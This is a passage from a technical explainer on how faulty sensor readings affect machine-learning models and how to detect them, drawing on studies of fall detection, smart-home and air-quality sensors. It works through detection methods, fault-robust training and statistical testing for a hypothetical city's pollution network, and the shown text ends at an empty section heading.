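In *Detection Mechanisms to Identify Data Biases*, Ottun, Asadi and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong labels affect fall detection, as part of SPATIAL, a research project funded by the European Union. Their dataset had 11,771 movement recordings from phones in the pockets of 30 people. They swapped the labels "fall" and "daily activity" at random, trained several models on data from 29 people and tested them on the remaining person, repeating this for all 30.

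With correct labels, a deep neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, were both 97% accurate. The network's accuracy fell to 90% with 10% of the labels wrong, 83% with 20% and 72% with 30%. The random forest's accuracy stayed at 97% with 10% wrong and fell to 93% with 30%. With 50% wrong, the labels contained no information, and every model was right about half the time.

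The random forest's advantage may not carry over to other tasks. When Budach and colleagues added random errors to the prices in a used-car dataset, the random forest and the single decision tree lost a lot of accuracy, while linear regression hardly changed. The dataset has 15,157 cars and only eight features, so a linear model has few parameters and many examples over which the errors can cancel out. On a dataset of 1,460 house prices with 79 features, linear regression got worse too. The forest may have done better in fall detection because a forest choosing between two classes can outvote a minority of wrong labels, whereas errors in prices feed into the average it predicts.

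Ottun and colleagues also simulated federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and share only model updates. They divided a set of medical images among five workers and gave some workers a class with entirely wrong labels. Test accuracy was 84% with no faulty workers and 83% with one, so combining the updates almost hid the effect of a single faulty worker. Accuracy fell to 80%, 72% and 69% with two, three and four. The trial used still images, so it provides little evidence about errors that build up over time in a sensor record.

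### Faults that begin after training

A model trained on good data can still fail when a sensor breaks. In *Impact Analysis of Erroneous Data on IoT Reliability*, Moore, Nugent and colleagues (2019) trained models to recognise activities in the home of a 26-year-old man. Their data covered 245 activities over 28 days, recorded by 14 switch-like sensors on doors, the toilet flush and other fixtures. They trained the models on a clean half of the data and tested them on the other half, corrupting one sensor at a time. In some tests the sensor went silent, and in others it "failed dirty" by sending false signals.

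The decision tree performed worst. Its F-measure, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 94.1% to 86.4% with silent sensors and to 67.8% with false signals. The structure of the tree explains much of the drop. It checked the bathroom door sensor first and, if that had not been triggered, the front door sensor. If the front door sensor had been triggered, the tree classified the man as leaving the house without checking any other sensors. When that sensor gave false signals, the score fell by 75%. The neural network and a naive Bayes classifier, which combines evidence from all the sensors, were over 30% more accurate with the same fault.

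The models were also more vulnerable to faults when their inputs recorded only whether a sensor had been triggered, rather than how often, although these yes-or-no inputs gave the tree and naive Bayes higher scores on clean data. A false signal from the toilet flush led naive Bayes to mislabel 22 activities as using the toilet when it had yes-or-no inputs, but only one when it had counts. All these results come from one small home, and the neural network's perfect score on clean data suggests that the task was easy.

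*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, May 2026) examines forecasting on a larger scale, using a set of tests called *SensorFault-Bench*. The tests use four datasets, which cover air pollution in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic near San Francisco. Each model receives 96 hours of readings, and the researchers apply one of eight simulated faults to them: drift, reduced amplitude, noise, spikes, stretched time, compressed time, stuck values or missing data. The severity varies at random from none to a fixed maximum.

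The faults affect only the inputs during use. The training data has no added faults, and the forecast targets remain intact, so the tests can't show what happens when a bad sensor also supplies the labels. For each fault, the researchers calculate a degradation ratio:

*degradation = mean squared error with the fault / mean squared error without it*

A ratio of 2 means the fault doubled the error. A model's main score is its highest ratio across the eight faults. The following results are for six-hour-ahead forecasts of fine particles in Beijing.

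| Model | Error on clean inputs | Highest ratio | Error under that fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.281 | 1.25 | 0.352 |
| ModernTCN, a convolutional network | 0.301 | 1.50 | 0.452 |
| DLinear, a linear model | 0.329 | 1.63 | 0.536 |
| PatchTST, a transformer | 0.338 | 1.38 | 0.465 |
| Chronos-2, trained in advance on other data | 0.349 | 1.23 | 0.429 |
| Repeating the last reading | 0.353 | 1.35 | 0.477 |
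| TSMixer, a network of simple layers | 0.359 | 1.15 | 0.414 |

The linear model was more accurate than repeating the last reading on clean inputs, but less accurate under its worst fault. TSMixer had the lowest ratio but also the highest error on clean inputs. A low ratio is therefore not enough to recommend a model, since an inaccurate model has less accuracy to lose. The recurrent network had the lowest error both with and without faults.

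PatchTST had the lowest error on clean traffic data, at 0.453 compared with 0.575 for ModernTCN. But faults multiplied PatchTST's error by up to 1.68 and ModernTCN's by up to 1.27, so ModernTCN had the lower error when each model was tested under its worst fault.

The same type of model can react differently to faulty readings after retraining. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the Beijing data three times, each with a different random starting point and a new search for the best settings. The errors on clean data were nearly the same, between 0.330 and 0.338, but the highest ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. The second version was especially sensitive to spikes, which a city would not have discovered by testing it only on clean data.

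### Training a model to tolerate faults

Fault augmentation adds simulated faults to the training inputs but keeps the correct labels, so that the model can learn to make the same forecast from damaged readings. Windmann and colleagues trained models on seven types of fault and tested them on the other eight to find out whether the models also tolerated types they had not been trained on.

The benefits were small and uneven. Averaged over five types of model, the highest degradation ratio on the traffic data fell by 0.025, 0.009 and 0.043 in three rounds of training. On the Beijing data it fell by 0.039 and 0.218 in the first two rounds and rose by 0.009 in the third. Most of the 0.218 drop came from the spike-sensitive version of PatchTST, whose ratio fell from 3.46 to 2.45 but was still by far the worst.

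Two other methods worked better on the Beijing data. Adversarial training looks for small changes to the inputs that increase the error and trains the model on them. It reduced the average ratio by 0.136 to 0.341, but slightly increased it on the traffic data. Randomised training disturbs the inputs at random. It reduced the Beijing ratio by 0.146 to 0.366, but raised the error on clean readings by 0.020 to 0.026. The straight-line example has the same trade-off, because adding noise during training flattens the slope, which reduces the error on noisy readings but increases it on clean ones.

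A method that improves accuracy on clean data can make faults more harmful. Reversible instance normalisation rescales each window of readings by its own average and spread. It lowered the error on clean transformer and traffic data, but increased the average degradation ratio on all four datasets in every round. This may be because a stuck or drifting sensor changes the average and spread of its window. Combining several models was the most consistent way to reduce error, but it did not always reduce the ratio. None of the seven methods helped with every model and dataset.

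These methods assume that the original training data is sound. When it is not, an older approach is to train a model, replace the readings that differ greatly from its predictions, and train again. Cheng and colleagues found that this did not help consistently. On the traffic data with 30% of readings corrupted, one version reduced the error from 0.295 with ordinary training on absolute loss to 0.233 when the corrupted readings were fixed values. It increased the error when the corruption was a constant offset or random error.

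Their own method, RobustTSF, calculates a smooth trend through the record, discards training windows whose latest readings are far from it, and trains on the rest with absolute loss. In the same test, it reduced the error for all three faults, to 0.243 for fixed values, 0.203 for offsets and 0.202 for random errors. *Contrastive Time Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (2025) reports that another method, Co-TSFA, has lower errors than RobustTSF when the test data contains long shifts in the readings, whether or not the training data does.

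Discarding unusual windows is risky for an air-quality alert system. When smoke from a fire reaches a sensor, its readings may rise from 12 to 150 within an hour, which is far from any smooth trend. RobustTSF could remove that hour from the inputs along with the faults, leaving the forecaster with fewer examples of how a smoke episode develops.

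## How can faulty readings be found without discarding real events?

Automatic fault detectors compare each reading with an expected value or pattern and flag large differences, but a large difference doesn't prove that the sensor has failed. *Smart Anomaly Detection in Sensor Systems* (Erhan, Ndubuaku and colleagues, 2020) lists four common sources of unusual sensor data: changes in the environment, malfunctions, lost or delayed messages, and attacks. A short circuit can make a particle sensor's readings jump just as smoke from a fire does. The example city needs to keep the readings caused by the fire in its training data and remove those caused by the short circuit.

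Detectors differ mainly in where the expected value of a reading comes from. Sharma and colleagues compared detectors that base it on fixed rules, neighbouring sensors, the sensor's own history or a learned model.

### Fixed rules

A range rule rejects values that the instrument cannot validly produce, such as a negative concentration, but it misses false values within the allowed range. If engineers base the upper limit on what a city usually records, the rule will also reject accurate readings of unusually severe pollution.

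A rate-of-change rule flags a reading that differs too much from the one before. With a limit of 50, it flags the 300 in the sequence 40, 41, 300, 39. Unless the software compares each reading with the last one it accepted, the rule also flags the correct 39, because the drop from 300 exceeds the limit too.

A variance rule calculates the standard deviation over a window of readings. It flags the whole window as noise if the result is unusually high, or as a stuck value if the result is zero. The window length matters. Sharma and colleagues show that, for a fault-free record of chlorophyll in a lake, windows of 1,000 readings could have led an automatic procedure to choose a bad threshold and flag good data.

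All of these rules tend to miss calibration faults, which don't make readings jump or stick.

### Predictions from neighbouring sensors

If two sensors usually rise and fall together, one can predict the other. The least-squares estimate of sensor A's reading from sensor B's is:

*estimate = A's average + (covariance of A and B / variance of B) × (B's reading − B's average)*

Suppose sensor A averages 20, sensor B averages 18, and the fraction is 0.8. When B reads 38, it is 20 above its average, so the estimate for A is 20 + 0.8 × 20, or 36. If A reads 60, it is 24 away from the estimate, and a detector with a limit of 15 flags it. Engineers can set the limit at the largest error in a fault-free training record. If the record contains some faults, they can lower the limit until the share of readings with errors above it matches the expected share of faulty readings.

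The method assumes that B works and that the relationship between the two sensors stays the same after training. It can catch spikes, stuck values, noise and offsets that begin after training. An offset already in the training record becomes part of A's average, so the detector treats it as normal. The method also misses faults that affect both sensors equally, doesn't identify the type of fault, and can mistake a bonfire beside sensor A for a malfunction.

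### Predictions from the sensor's own history

Pollution and temperature follow daily cycles, so the expected value can also come from the sensor's earlier readings. Sharma and colleagues used a seasonal ARIMA model, a standard forecasting method for data with a repeating pattern. Leaving out its adjustments for recent forecast errors, the prediction for eight o'clock is:

*forecast = today's reading at seven + (yesterday's at eight − yesterday's at seven)*

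If readings rose from 25 to 40 yesterday and today's reading at seven is 22, the forecast is 37. This assumes that today resembles yesterday, which may not be true on the first day of a school holiday. But the method doesn't need readings from neighbouring sensors, so it can still work when every sensor fails at once, as the sensors in the Berkeley laboratory did when their batteries ran down.

Long faults are harder to catch by forecasting, because each forecast starts from a reading that may already be false. When the researchers added strong noise to temperature records, forecasting one reading ahead caught 50% of the faulty readings if the noise lasted half an hour but only 9% if it lasted six hours. Forecasting up to an hour ahead caught 41% with the half-hour noise and 33% with the six-hour noise. Longer-range forecasts are less certain, so engineers must allow larger differences between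 the forecast and the reading before flagging a fault. Slow drift can pass unnoticed because each reading is close to the last.

### Learned models of normal and faulty behaviour

A hidden Markov model assumes that a system switches between states that nobody observes directly. For a temperature sensor, Sharma and colleagues suggest five states: day, night, spike, noise and stuck value. Training estimates how likely each reading is in each state and how often one state follows another. The model then finds the most likely sequence of states behind new readings, so it can detect a fault and identify its type.

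Training the model requires examples of faults, which the researchers created artificially. When weak noise affected 3,000 readings, the model found 71% of them, compared with 23% for the neighbour method. When noise affected only 100 readings, there were too few examples to train it. The five states also do not cover an offset or slow drift.

The next table shows how well the methods found real spikes in the records of the 64 weather stations.

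| Method | Spikes found | Good readings flagged, as a share of all readings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | 35.3% | under 0.01% |
| Neighbouring sensors | 69.8% | 0.01% |
| History, one reading ahead | 96.7% | 0.02% |
| History, up to an hour ahead | 76.7% | 3% |
| Flag only if all methods agree | 25% | under 0.01% |
| Flag if any method does | 98.9% | 3% |

Only about 0.01% of the readings were spikes, so even with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, the most successful single method flagged roughly two good readings for every spike it found. Flagging every reading that any method flagged produced about 300 false alarms per spike. The researchers identified the spikes by eye and with the rate-of-change rule, so the table shows how well the methods agreed with those judgments, not with an independent record of faults.

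### CUSUM: adding up small deviations

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, can find drift that is too small to stand out in any one reading. It keeps a running total of the differences between readings and their expected values, subtracts a small allowance each time and never lets the total fall below zero:

*new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + deviation − allowance)*

Suppose the city compares sensor 41's daily average with an estimate from its neighbours. The differences normally have a standard deviation of 5 micrograms, and a simple detector raises an alarm when the difference reaches 15. For CUSUM, the city sets the allowance at 2.5 and the alarm threshold at 20. The sensor then begins to drift upwards.

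| Day | Deviation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 22 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 7, although no deviation has come close to 15. In a healthy sensor, positive and negative deviations tend to cancel out, and the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero. A second sum with the signs reversed catches downward drift. Lowering the allowance detects smaller drifts but causes more false alarms.

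CUSUM detects a lasting change without identifying its cause. If roadworks divert traffic past sensor 41 for a month, the sum rises just as it does when the sensor drifts.

### When rain looks like a fault

Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, tested how often detectors mistake real events for faults. Their sensors, placed around turtle nests in a Maryland wetland, measured soil moisture and the temperature inside the sensor boxes. They analysed data from three sites over about five months in 2007. A weather station 700 metres away recorded 21 major rain events totalling 158 hours.

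The researchers trained the detectors on a month of cleaned data. They then added artificial spikes and noise to the remaining data to count both the rain readings wrongly flagged as faults and the faults the detectors missed. According to the paper's summary, the detectors labelled up to 45% of the event measurements as faults.

Many of the rate-of-change rule's errors came in the first half hour of rain, when soil moisture jumps. Raising the limit reduced total errors but left many in that half hour. The variance rule failed because soil moisture hardly varies except when it rains. A tolerance wide enough to accept readings taken during rain also missed most of the faults.

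The neighbour method gave these results:

| Measurement | Rain readings labelled as faults | Artificial faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 46.3% | 50.03% |
| Box temperature | 0.3% | 77.19% |

Rain affected the moisture sensors differently because soil varies from place to place. In one storm, the readings from two sensors rose together while the third sensor responded much less. The temperature detector almost never flagged rain as a fault, but it missed more than three quarters of the faults.

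The percentages depend on the three sites and on the faults the researchers chose to add. The researchers also didn't know which of the original readings were faulty, so a real fault flagged during rain would have counted as a wrongly flagged event. Still, the pattern is a serious warning for anyone who filters training data, because a detector that removed 46% of 50 smoky hours would leave only 27.

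### Waiting, event signatures and other kinds of sensor

Gupchup and colleagues recommend holding suspect readings until more data arrives, because the start of a rainstorm can look like a spike. So can the start of smoke. The sequence 12, 150, 13, 12 is probably a spike, while 12, 150, 130, 100 is probably smoke that is clearing. Waiting is a problem for an alert system, which may need to act on the first 150, but it is much less of a problem for training, since the city might retrain its forecaster only once a month. The city can therefore send a provisional alert at once and decide later whether the reading belongs in the training set.

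The later readings are useful only if engineers know what an event looks like. For example, soil moisture rises suddenly in rain and then falls gradually as the ground dries. The researchers suggest extracting such patterns from past events with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a dataset varies. They hadn't yet tested this, and it would help little with kinds of events the network has never recorded.

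Comparing different kinds of sensor can quickly help show whether an unusual reading is a fault or a real event. Rain cools the sensor box as well as wetting the soil, whereas a loose wire in the moisture sensor does not affect the thermometer. Smoke from a fire may raise carbon monoxide along with fine particles, while dirt on a lens affects only the particle readings. A humidity sensor can show when damp air is the more likely cause of a high particle reading. Neighbouring particle sensors can also help confirm smoke, if the software allows time for it to travel between them. Residents' reports could also support a reading if the residents are reliable and report independently.

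### Finding drift without a reference instrument

Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues compared different kinds of sensor to detect drift. For each sensor in their Brussels devices, they trained a random forest to predict its reading from all the other sensors in the same device. They then monitored the prediction errors with CUSUM and three other statistical tests, and combined the results by weighted vote. An alarm counted only if it persisted for 15 consecutive samples.

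The artificial drift in their tests grew steadily to a quarter of the sensor's normal range. The averages for seven of the measured quantities were:

| Quantity | Drifting samples flagged | Healthy samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet B | 100.0% | 4.1% |
| Carbon monoxide | 99.2% | 3.8% |
| Particles up to 1 micrometre | 93.0% | 4.3% |
| Carbon dioxide | 69.8% | 33.9% |
| Volatile organic compounds | 64.7% | 32.4% |
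| Visible light | 60.3% | 2.5% |
| Air pressure | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The detector worked well only where other sensors could predict the quantity closely. It found at least 98% of the drifting light samples in the three devices that also measured ultraviolet light, but only 3% in one of the two devices that didn't, and none in the other. The results for carbon dioxide and volatile compounds are too poor for practical use because the detector raised false alarms during a third of healthy operation, so an alarm is weak evidence of drift.

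The result for small particles probably overstates how well the detector would find a dirty lens. The same optical module measures particles up to 1, 2.5 and 10 micrometres, and the detector used the two larger sizes to predict the smallest. The researchers added drift to one measurement at a time, but dirt would probably shift all three together, so the relationship between them might barely change.

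An alarm also doesn't show which sensor is faulty, because the error could come from the sensor being predicted, from one of the sensors used to predict it, or from new environmental conditions. The researchers therefore advise getting independent evidence before removing or recalibrating anything.

### Finding several faulty sensors in a home

Tureis, which Borhani and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to identify the faulty sensors themselves. It is a small transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another. During training, the software hides all the data from randomly chosen sensors in a five-minute window, and the network learns to reconstruct it from the rest. In use, the software flags a sensor when its smoothed reconstruction error exceeds the highest error seen in clean data. It then hides that sensor from the network and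 keeps checking the others, so that one faulty sensor doesn't obscure another.

The researchers tested Tureis on records from five homes with one to nine residents. From each home, they used 500 hours for training, 100 hours for setting the limits and 180 hours for testing, and they added artificial faults to copies of the test data. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged sensors that were faulty with the share of faulty sensors that were flagged. With one faulty sensor, Tureis improved the average F1 score by 7.6%, 21.0% and 25.0% over three earlier methods. With up to five faulty sensors, it improved the score by 17.6% and 35.4% over two of them; the third cannot locate several faults at once.

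Running Tureis takes little computing power. A Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, took about 1.5 milliseconds to process each minute of data with one fault and 4.1 milliseconds with several.

Tureis found every case of drift and excess noise in these tests. Spikes were the hardest fault to find, and Tureis could also miss sensors that went silent or got stuck at a normal value. Despite its perfect score for drift, it could still miss the slow drift of an ageing air sensor. It reduces each minute of numeric data to four yes-or-no values, which describe how many readings arrived and how much they fluctuated. These values don't include the level of the readings, so a drift of half a microgram a month would barely change them.

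Tureis ignores a flagged sensor in all later windows. If it flagged a sensor as faulty for detecting the first signs of a fire, it would keep ignoring that sensor during the fire. An operator would need a way to restore sensors after checking them.

### Trust scores for individual readings

The quality of a sensor's data can change within a day, so some researchers rate stretches of data instead of whole devices. In *IoT Data Trust Evaluation via Machine Learning*, Tadj, Arablouei and Dedeoğlu (2023) trained models to classify two-hour stretches of temperature data from the 54 sensors in the Berkeley laboratory as trustworthy or untrustworthy. The models used ten numbers describing how quickly the readings fluctuated and seven describing how closely they followed those of neighbouring sensors.

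The researchers knew of no real dataset with reliable trust labels, so they made untrustworthy data by replacing parts of the record with random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. They adjusted the walks to follow the original trend. A neural network classified 91% of cases correctly. A method that needed labels for only about 10% of the data did nearly as well.

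Many earlier projects did without labels by letting an algorithm sort data into two clusters, then treating one as trustworthy. This performed much worse. Training a second model on the cluster labels changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, because that model mostly learned to reproduce the clusters.

The 91% figure still depends on questionable labels. Tadj and colleagues treated all the original readings as trustworthy except those at least three standard deviations from the average. Failing batteries had corrupted a substantial part of the Berkeley record, so some faulty readings may have counted as trustworthy. Readings from a rare but genuine event could have exceeded the same limit and counted as untrustworthy.

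### Redundant sensors and their credibility

When several sensors measure the same thing, an operator can estimate the true value and each sensor's reliability at the same time. Researchers call this truth discovery, and first developed it for conflicting reports from people. *A new paradigm of reliable sensing with field-deployed electrochemical sensors* (Saha, Sedaghat and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to chemical sensors. Its algorithm gives more weight to sensors that often agree with the estimated signal, uses those weights to improve the estimate, and repeats the process. It starts each new period with the sensors' credibility from earlier periods.

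Remembering each sensor's past credibility allows a reliable minority to outvote an unreliable majority. Suppose two sensors with a past credibility of 0.9 read 40, and three with a credibility of 0.1 read 60. A simple majority vote gives 60, but weighting the votes by credibility gives 40, by 1.8 votes to 0.3.

In tests on real sensor data, Saha and colleagues found that the method could work when more than 80% of the sensors were unreliable, whereas simple voting fails when more than half are. The formula they fitted to their results gives a limit that rises with the size of the group, from about 61% for four sensors to 76% for ten, and approaches 86% for very large groups.

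In a field test, four sensors measured nitrate on a farm for 22 days. The test passed the limit after 12 or 13 days, when three sensors had become partly or fully unreliable and the group estimate began to jump at random. The researchers got much better results when they corrected each sensor as it drifted, by subtracting the average gap between its readings and the group estimate. The typical error over the whole period was then 0.06 millimoles per litre.

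However, the corrections have no outside reference. If most of the sensors are faulty from the start or drift together, the group estimate moves with them, and the algorithm may penalise the few that are still accurate. An attacker could also defeat the method by altering the most trusted sensors.

Saha and colleagues' sensors all measured the same solution, but the city's 100 sensors measure the air in different streets. If buses make the air at the depot 8 micrograms dirtier than elsewhere, correcting the depot's sensor towards the group would erase that difference. To use the method safely, the city would need several sensors on the same lamp post.

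### Are the simulated faults realistic?

Most of these results come from artificial faults, so researchers know exactly which readings are wrong. Real damage can be more complicated. In *Sensing the Unknowns* (2024), Attarha and Förster tested whether a detector trained on simulated faults could recognise real ones. They collected readings from sensors that had aged, been overheated or become covered in soil. They then trained classifiers on healthy readings and one or more kinds of simulated fault.

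The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a boundary, on three of the four test sets.

| Faults used in training | Aged or overheated humidity sensor | Soiled humidity sensor | Overheated carbon dioxide sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 61.30% | 44.13% | 62.81% |
| Noise | 61.30% | 44.13% | 50.07% |
| Offset | 70.48% | 79.31% | 81.25% |
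| Gain | 79.34% | 77.93% | 87.55% |
| Noise, gain and offset | 84.41% | 83.44% | 88.60% |
| Real faults | 85.28% | 84.82% | 88.93% |

The classifiers with the lowest scores performed even worse than their accuracy suggests. The paper's other measures imply that the one with 61.30% accuracy gave every humidity reading the same label, so it had learned nothing useful about the real fault. Training on a combination of three simple faults brought accuracy close to that achieved by training on real faults.

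Combining all three simulated faults was not the best choice for every model. On the aged or overheated humidity sensor, a neural network reached 75.30% with all three and 86.44% with only gain and noise. For temperature, neither classifier exceeded 67% with any training set. Attarha and Förster also chose the size of each simulated fault that gave the best result, so the simulated data probably looks more useful than it would be to someone without real faults to test on.

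Tadj and colleagues found a similar problem between two kinds of artificial data. Models trained on simple drift performed poorly on the subtler random walks, while models trained on random walks could still recognise drift. Tureis and the Brussels detector avoid part of this problem because their main models learn only from healthy data, but their reported detection rates still depend on which faults the researchers chose to simulate.

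Maintenance records could provide a more realistic test. Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues describe a study in which Lin and colleagues used such records to support a list of real malfunctions among more than 10,000 particle sensors over about eight months. The example city could start a similar list by having technicians record what they find whenever they inspect a flagged sensor.

### What to do with flagged readings before training

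How best to treat a flagged reading depends on whether it came from a fault or a real event, which the city may not know. Suppose sensor 41 jumps to 150 when the estimate from neighbouring sensors is 14. The reading of 150 would be used as a training label for the forecaster.

| Treatment | If the sensor failed and the true value was 14 | If smoke really reached 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The label is 136 too high | The label is correct |
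| Delete it | The city loses one ordinary hour | The city loses a rare smoky hour |
| Replace it with 14 | The label is correct | The label is 136 too low |
| Give it a weight of 0.3 | A wrong label has 30% of its usual influence | A correct label has 30% of its usual influence |

Deletion is safest for confirmed faults, especially when they affect ordinary hours that the record contains in abundance, and riskiest for unusual hours.

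Imputation replaces a missing or suspect value with an estimate. This keeps the record complete, but the estimate can be worse than a gap. Sharma and colleagues replaced readings that the neighbour method had flagged, then ran a history-based detector on the result. For weak noise lasting six hours, the combination found 40.2% of the faulty readings, compared with 35.9% and 7.4% for the two methods alone. For noise lasting half an hour, it found 25.4%, while the history-based detector alone found 37.3%. Some of the replaced readings had been correct, and bad estimates could cause the second detector to flag them as faulty.

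Simple replacements for missing or invalid readings can also create new faults. Mohandas Sivakumar and colleagues filled gaps in their drift detector's input data by repeating the previous value, which makes a gap look the same as a stuck sensor. For calibration, they set impossible readings from two gas sensors to zero before calculating hourly averages. If ten readings in an hour are 50 and two are invalid, the average becomes about 42 instead of 50. Leaving out the invalid readings would avoid that error.

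Correcting faulty readings preserves more information than deleting them, but it requires the fault to follow a regular pattern. In a laboratory test by Saha and colleagues, four of ten nitrate sensors were faulty. Two had shifted by a constant amount, and subtracting that amount from their readings made them useful again. The other two failed erratically, so the algorithm continued to give them little weight.

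Down-weighting is a compromise between keeping and discarding readings that remain uncertain. If three of ten flagged readings are real smoke and all ten get a weight of 0.3, the real ones contribute 0.9 to training instead of 3, and the false ones 2.1 instead of 7. This reduces the harm from the false readings, but they still make up 70% of the flagged readings' total weight. Lowering that share requires giving real events higher weights than false readings, which takes evidence to distinguish them, such as a carbon monoxide reading.

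The city should therefore store the raw value, the flag and any correction separately, so that it can change its decision later. It can fill gaps in the model's inputs if it marks which values are estimates, but it should avoid using estimates as labels. It can also train one forecaster with the uncertain readings and one without, then compare their forecasts with reference station readings from smoky hours kept out of training. If the forecaster trained without the uncertain readings does worse, the detector has probably been removing readings of real smoke.

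## When is an unusual reading or pattern statistically significant?

A fault detector needs a limit beyond which it treats a difference as unusual. Statistical tests help engineers choose that limit by estimating how often a working sensor would exceed it by chance.

Every test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing unusual has happened. For sensor 41, the null hypothesis could be that the gap between its hourly reading and an estimate based on its neighbours is just the usual random variation. Suppose these differences follow a normal distribution and in the past have had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 micrograms. This hour the difference is 24 micrograms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.016.

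If the city flags every reading with a p-value below 0.01, which means every difference above about 26 micrograms, it will have a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of readings from healthy sensors that it flags. Power is the probability of flagging a real fault, and it depends on the fault's size. The test has about 80% power against a fault that adds 34 micrograms but only 6% against one that adds 10, so a reading that passes is weak evidence that the sensor works.

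The chance that sensor 41 is healthy depends partly on how common faults are, so a p-value of 0.016 doesn't mean that chance is 1.6%. The p-value also doesn't measure how wrong the reading is or identify its cause, since smoke and a short circuit could produce the same p-value.

The calculation also assumes that the data is normally distributed. Nieto, Aguilera and López-de-Ipiña (2021) warn in *Analyzing Particularities of Sensor Datasets for Supporting Data Understanding and Preparation* that sensor data does not always meet this assumption. In *A Quality Control Methodology for Heterogeneous Vehicular Data Streams*, Remoundou, Alexakis and colleagues (2022) flagged car-sensor readings more than three standard deviations from the average. They assumed a normal distribution because their sample was large, but a large sample makes averages roughly normal, not individual readings. Even if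 the data were perfectly normal and free of faults, the rule would flag about 1,600 of their 597,549 readings for each variable.

A conformal p-value avoids the assumption by ranking the new difference among past ones from healthy sensors:

*p = (past differences at least as large + 1) / (all past differences + 1)*

If 15 of 999 past differences were at least as large as 24, the p-value is 16/1,000, or 0.016. The calculation assumes that the past differences are comparable with the new one, so a record from summer may give misleading p-values in winter.

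### Testing 100 sensors every hour

The example city runs 2,400 of these tests a day. If five readings are faulty and the test has 80% power against each fault, a typical day at the 1% threshold looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy readings | 24 | 2,371 |
| Faulty readings | 4 | 1 |

Only 4 of the 28 alarms are real. The false-alarm rate is 1% of healthy readings, yet 86% of the alarms are false.

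The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day at or below 5%, the city would flag only p-values of at most 0.05/2,400, or about 0.00002. The 5% bound holds however the tests are related, but the correction raises the limit from 26 to 43 micrograms. Power against the 34-microgram fault falls from 80% to about 20%, so the city would find one of the five faults instead of four. Conformal p-values this small require at least 47,999 past differences, which is five and a half years of hourly data from one sensor.

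Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The city sorts the day's p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit of its rank × 0.05/2,400. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that one and all the smaller ones.

Suppose the five smallest p-values on another day are these, with the first four coming from large faults and the fifth from a healthy sensor:

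| Rank | p-value | Limit for this rank | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000021 | flag | flag |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.000042 | flag | pass |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.000063 | flag | pass |
| 4 | 0.00008 | 0.000083 | flag | pass |
| 5 | 0.00040 | 0.000104 | pass | pass |

The third p-value exceeds its limit, but the procedure still flags it because the fourth is within its limit. Both methods miss faults too small to produce such low p-values.

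*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the false discovery rate is an average, so the share of alarms that are false in a single batch can be much higher. For example, any alarm raised on a day without faults is false.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but the city's tests may not qualify because they share neighbouring sensors and weather. Benjamini and Yekutieli's version makes the guarantee hold under any dependence by tightening the limits, by a factor of about 8.4 for 2,400 tests. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a traffic-anomaly detector exceeded its 5% target for false discoveries with the original procedure. With the stricter version, the rate was 4.1% for artificial anomalies and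 3.8% for real events, while the share of anomalies found fell from 76% to 72%.

### Why 720 readings can count as 38

Pollution at nine o'clock is usually close to pollution at eight, so the second reading adds little new information. Suppose the correlation between consecutive readings is r, between readings two hours apart r², and so on. The variance of an average of n readings is then larger than for independent readings by a factor of about:

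*1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) / (1 − r)*

Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size:

*effective sample size = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)*

A month of 720 hourly readings with r = 0.9 has an effective sample size of about 38. Suppose the differences between a sensor and a reference station average 1 microgram over that month, with a standard deviation of 10 and the same correlation. Treating the hours as independent gives a standard error of 0.37 and a p-value of about 0.007. Correcting for the correlation gives a standard error of 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.54, so the offset could easily be chance.

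Cutting a recording into overlapping windows creates the same problem. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, studied models that recognise people's activities from wearable sensors. Overlapping the test windows by 75% produced nearly four times as many windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much information. In simulations with two equally accurate models, a test that treated the windows as independent found a difference 16.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Correcting for correlation between windows reduced this to 7.2%.

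The correction was not enough for claims about new people. The false-positive rate was 72.4% when each window counted as independent and 66.2% after the correction, but 5.5% when each person counted once. To claim that a forecaster works on streets without sensors, the city should likewise count each street, not each hour, as one independent observation.

Block resampling estimates uncertainty without a formula for the correlation. For example, the city could divide 30 days of differences into 15 two-day blocks, draw 15 blocks at random with replacement, join them and calculate the average. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the average varies by chance. Keeping the readings within each block in order preserves most of their correlation. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that shuffling individual readings would destroy it. Blocks that are too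 short also lose the correlation, while very long blocks leave too few to draw from.

### Testing for distribution shift

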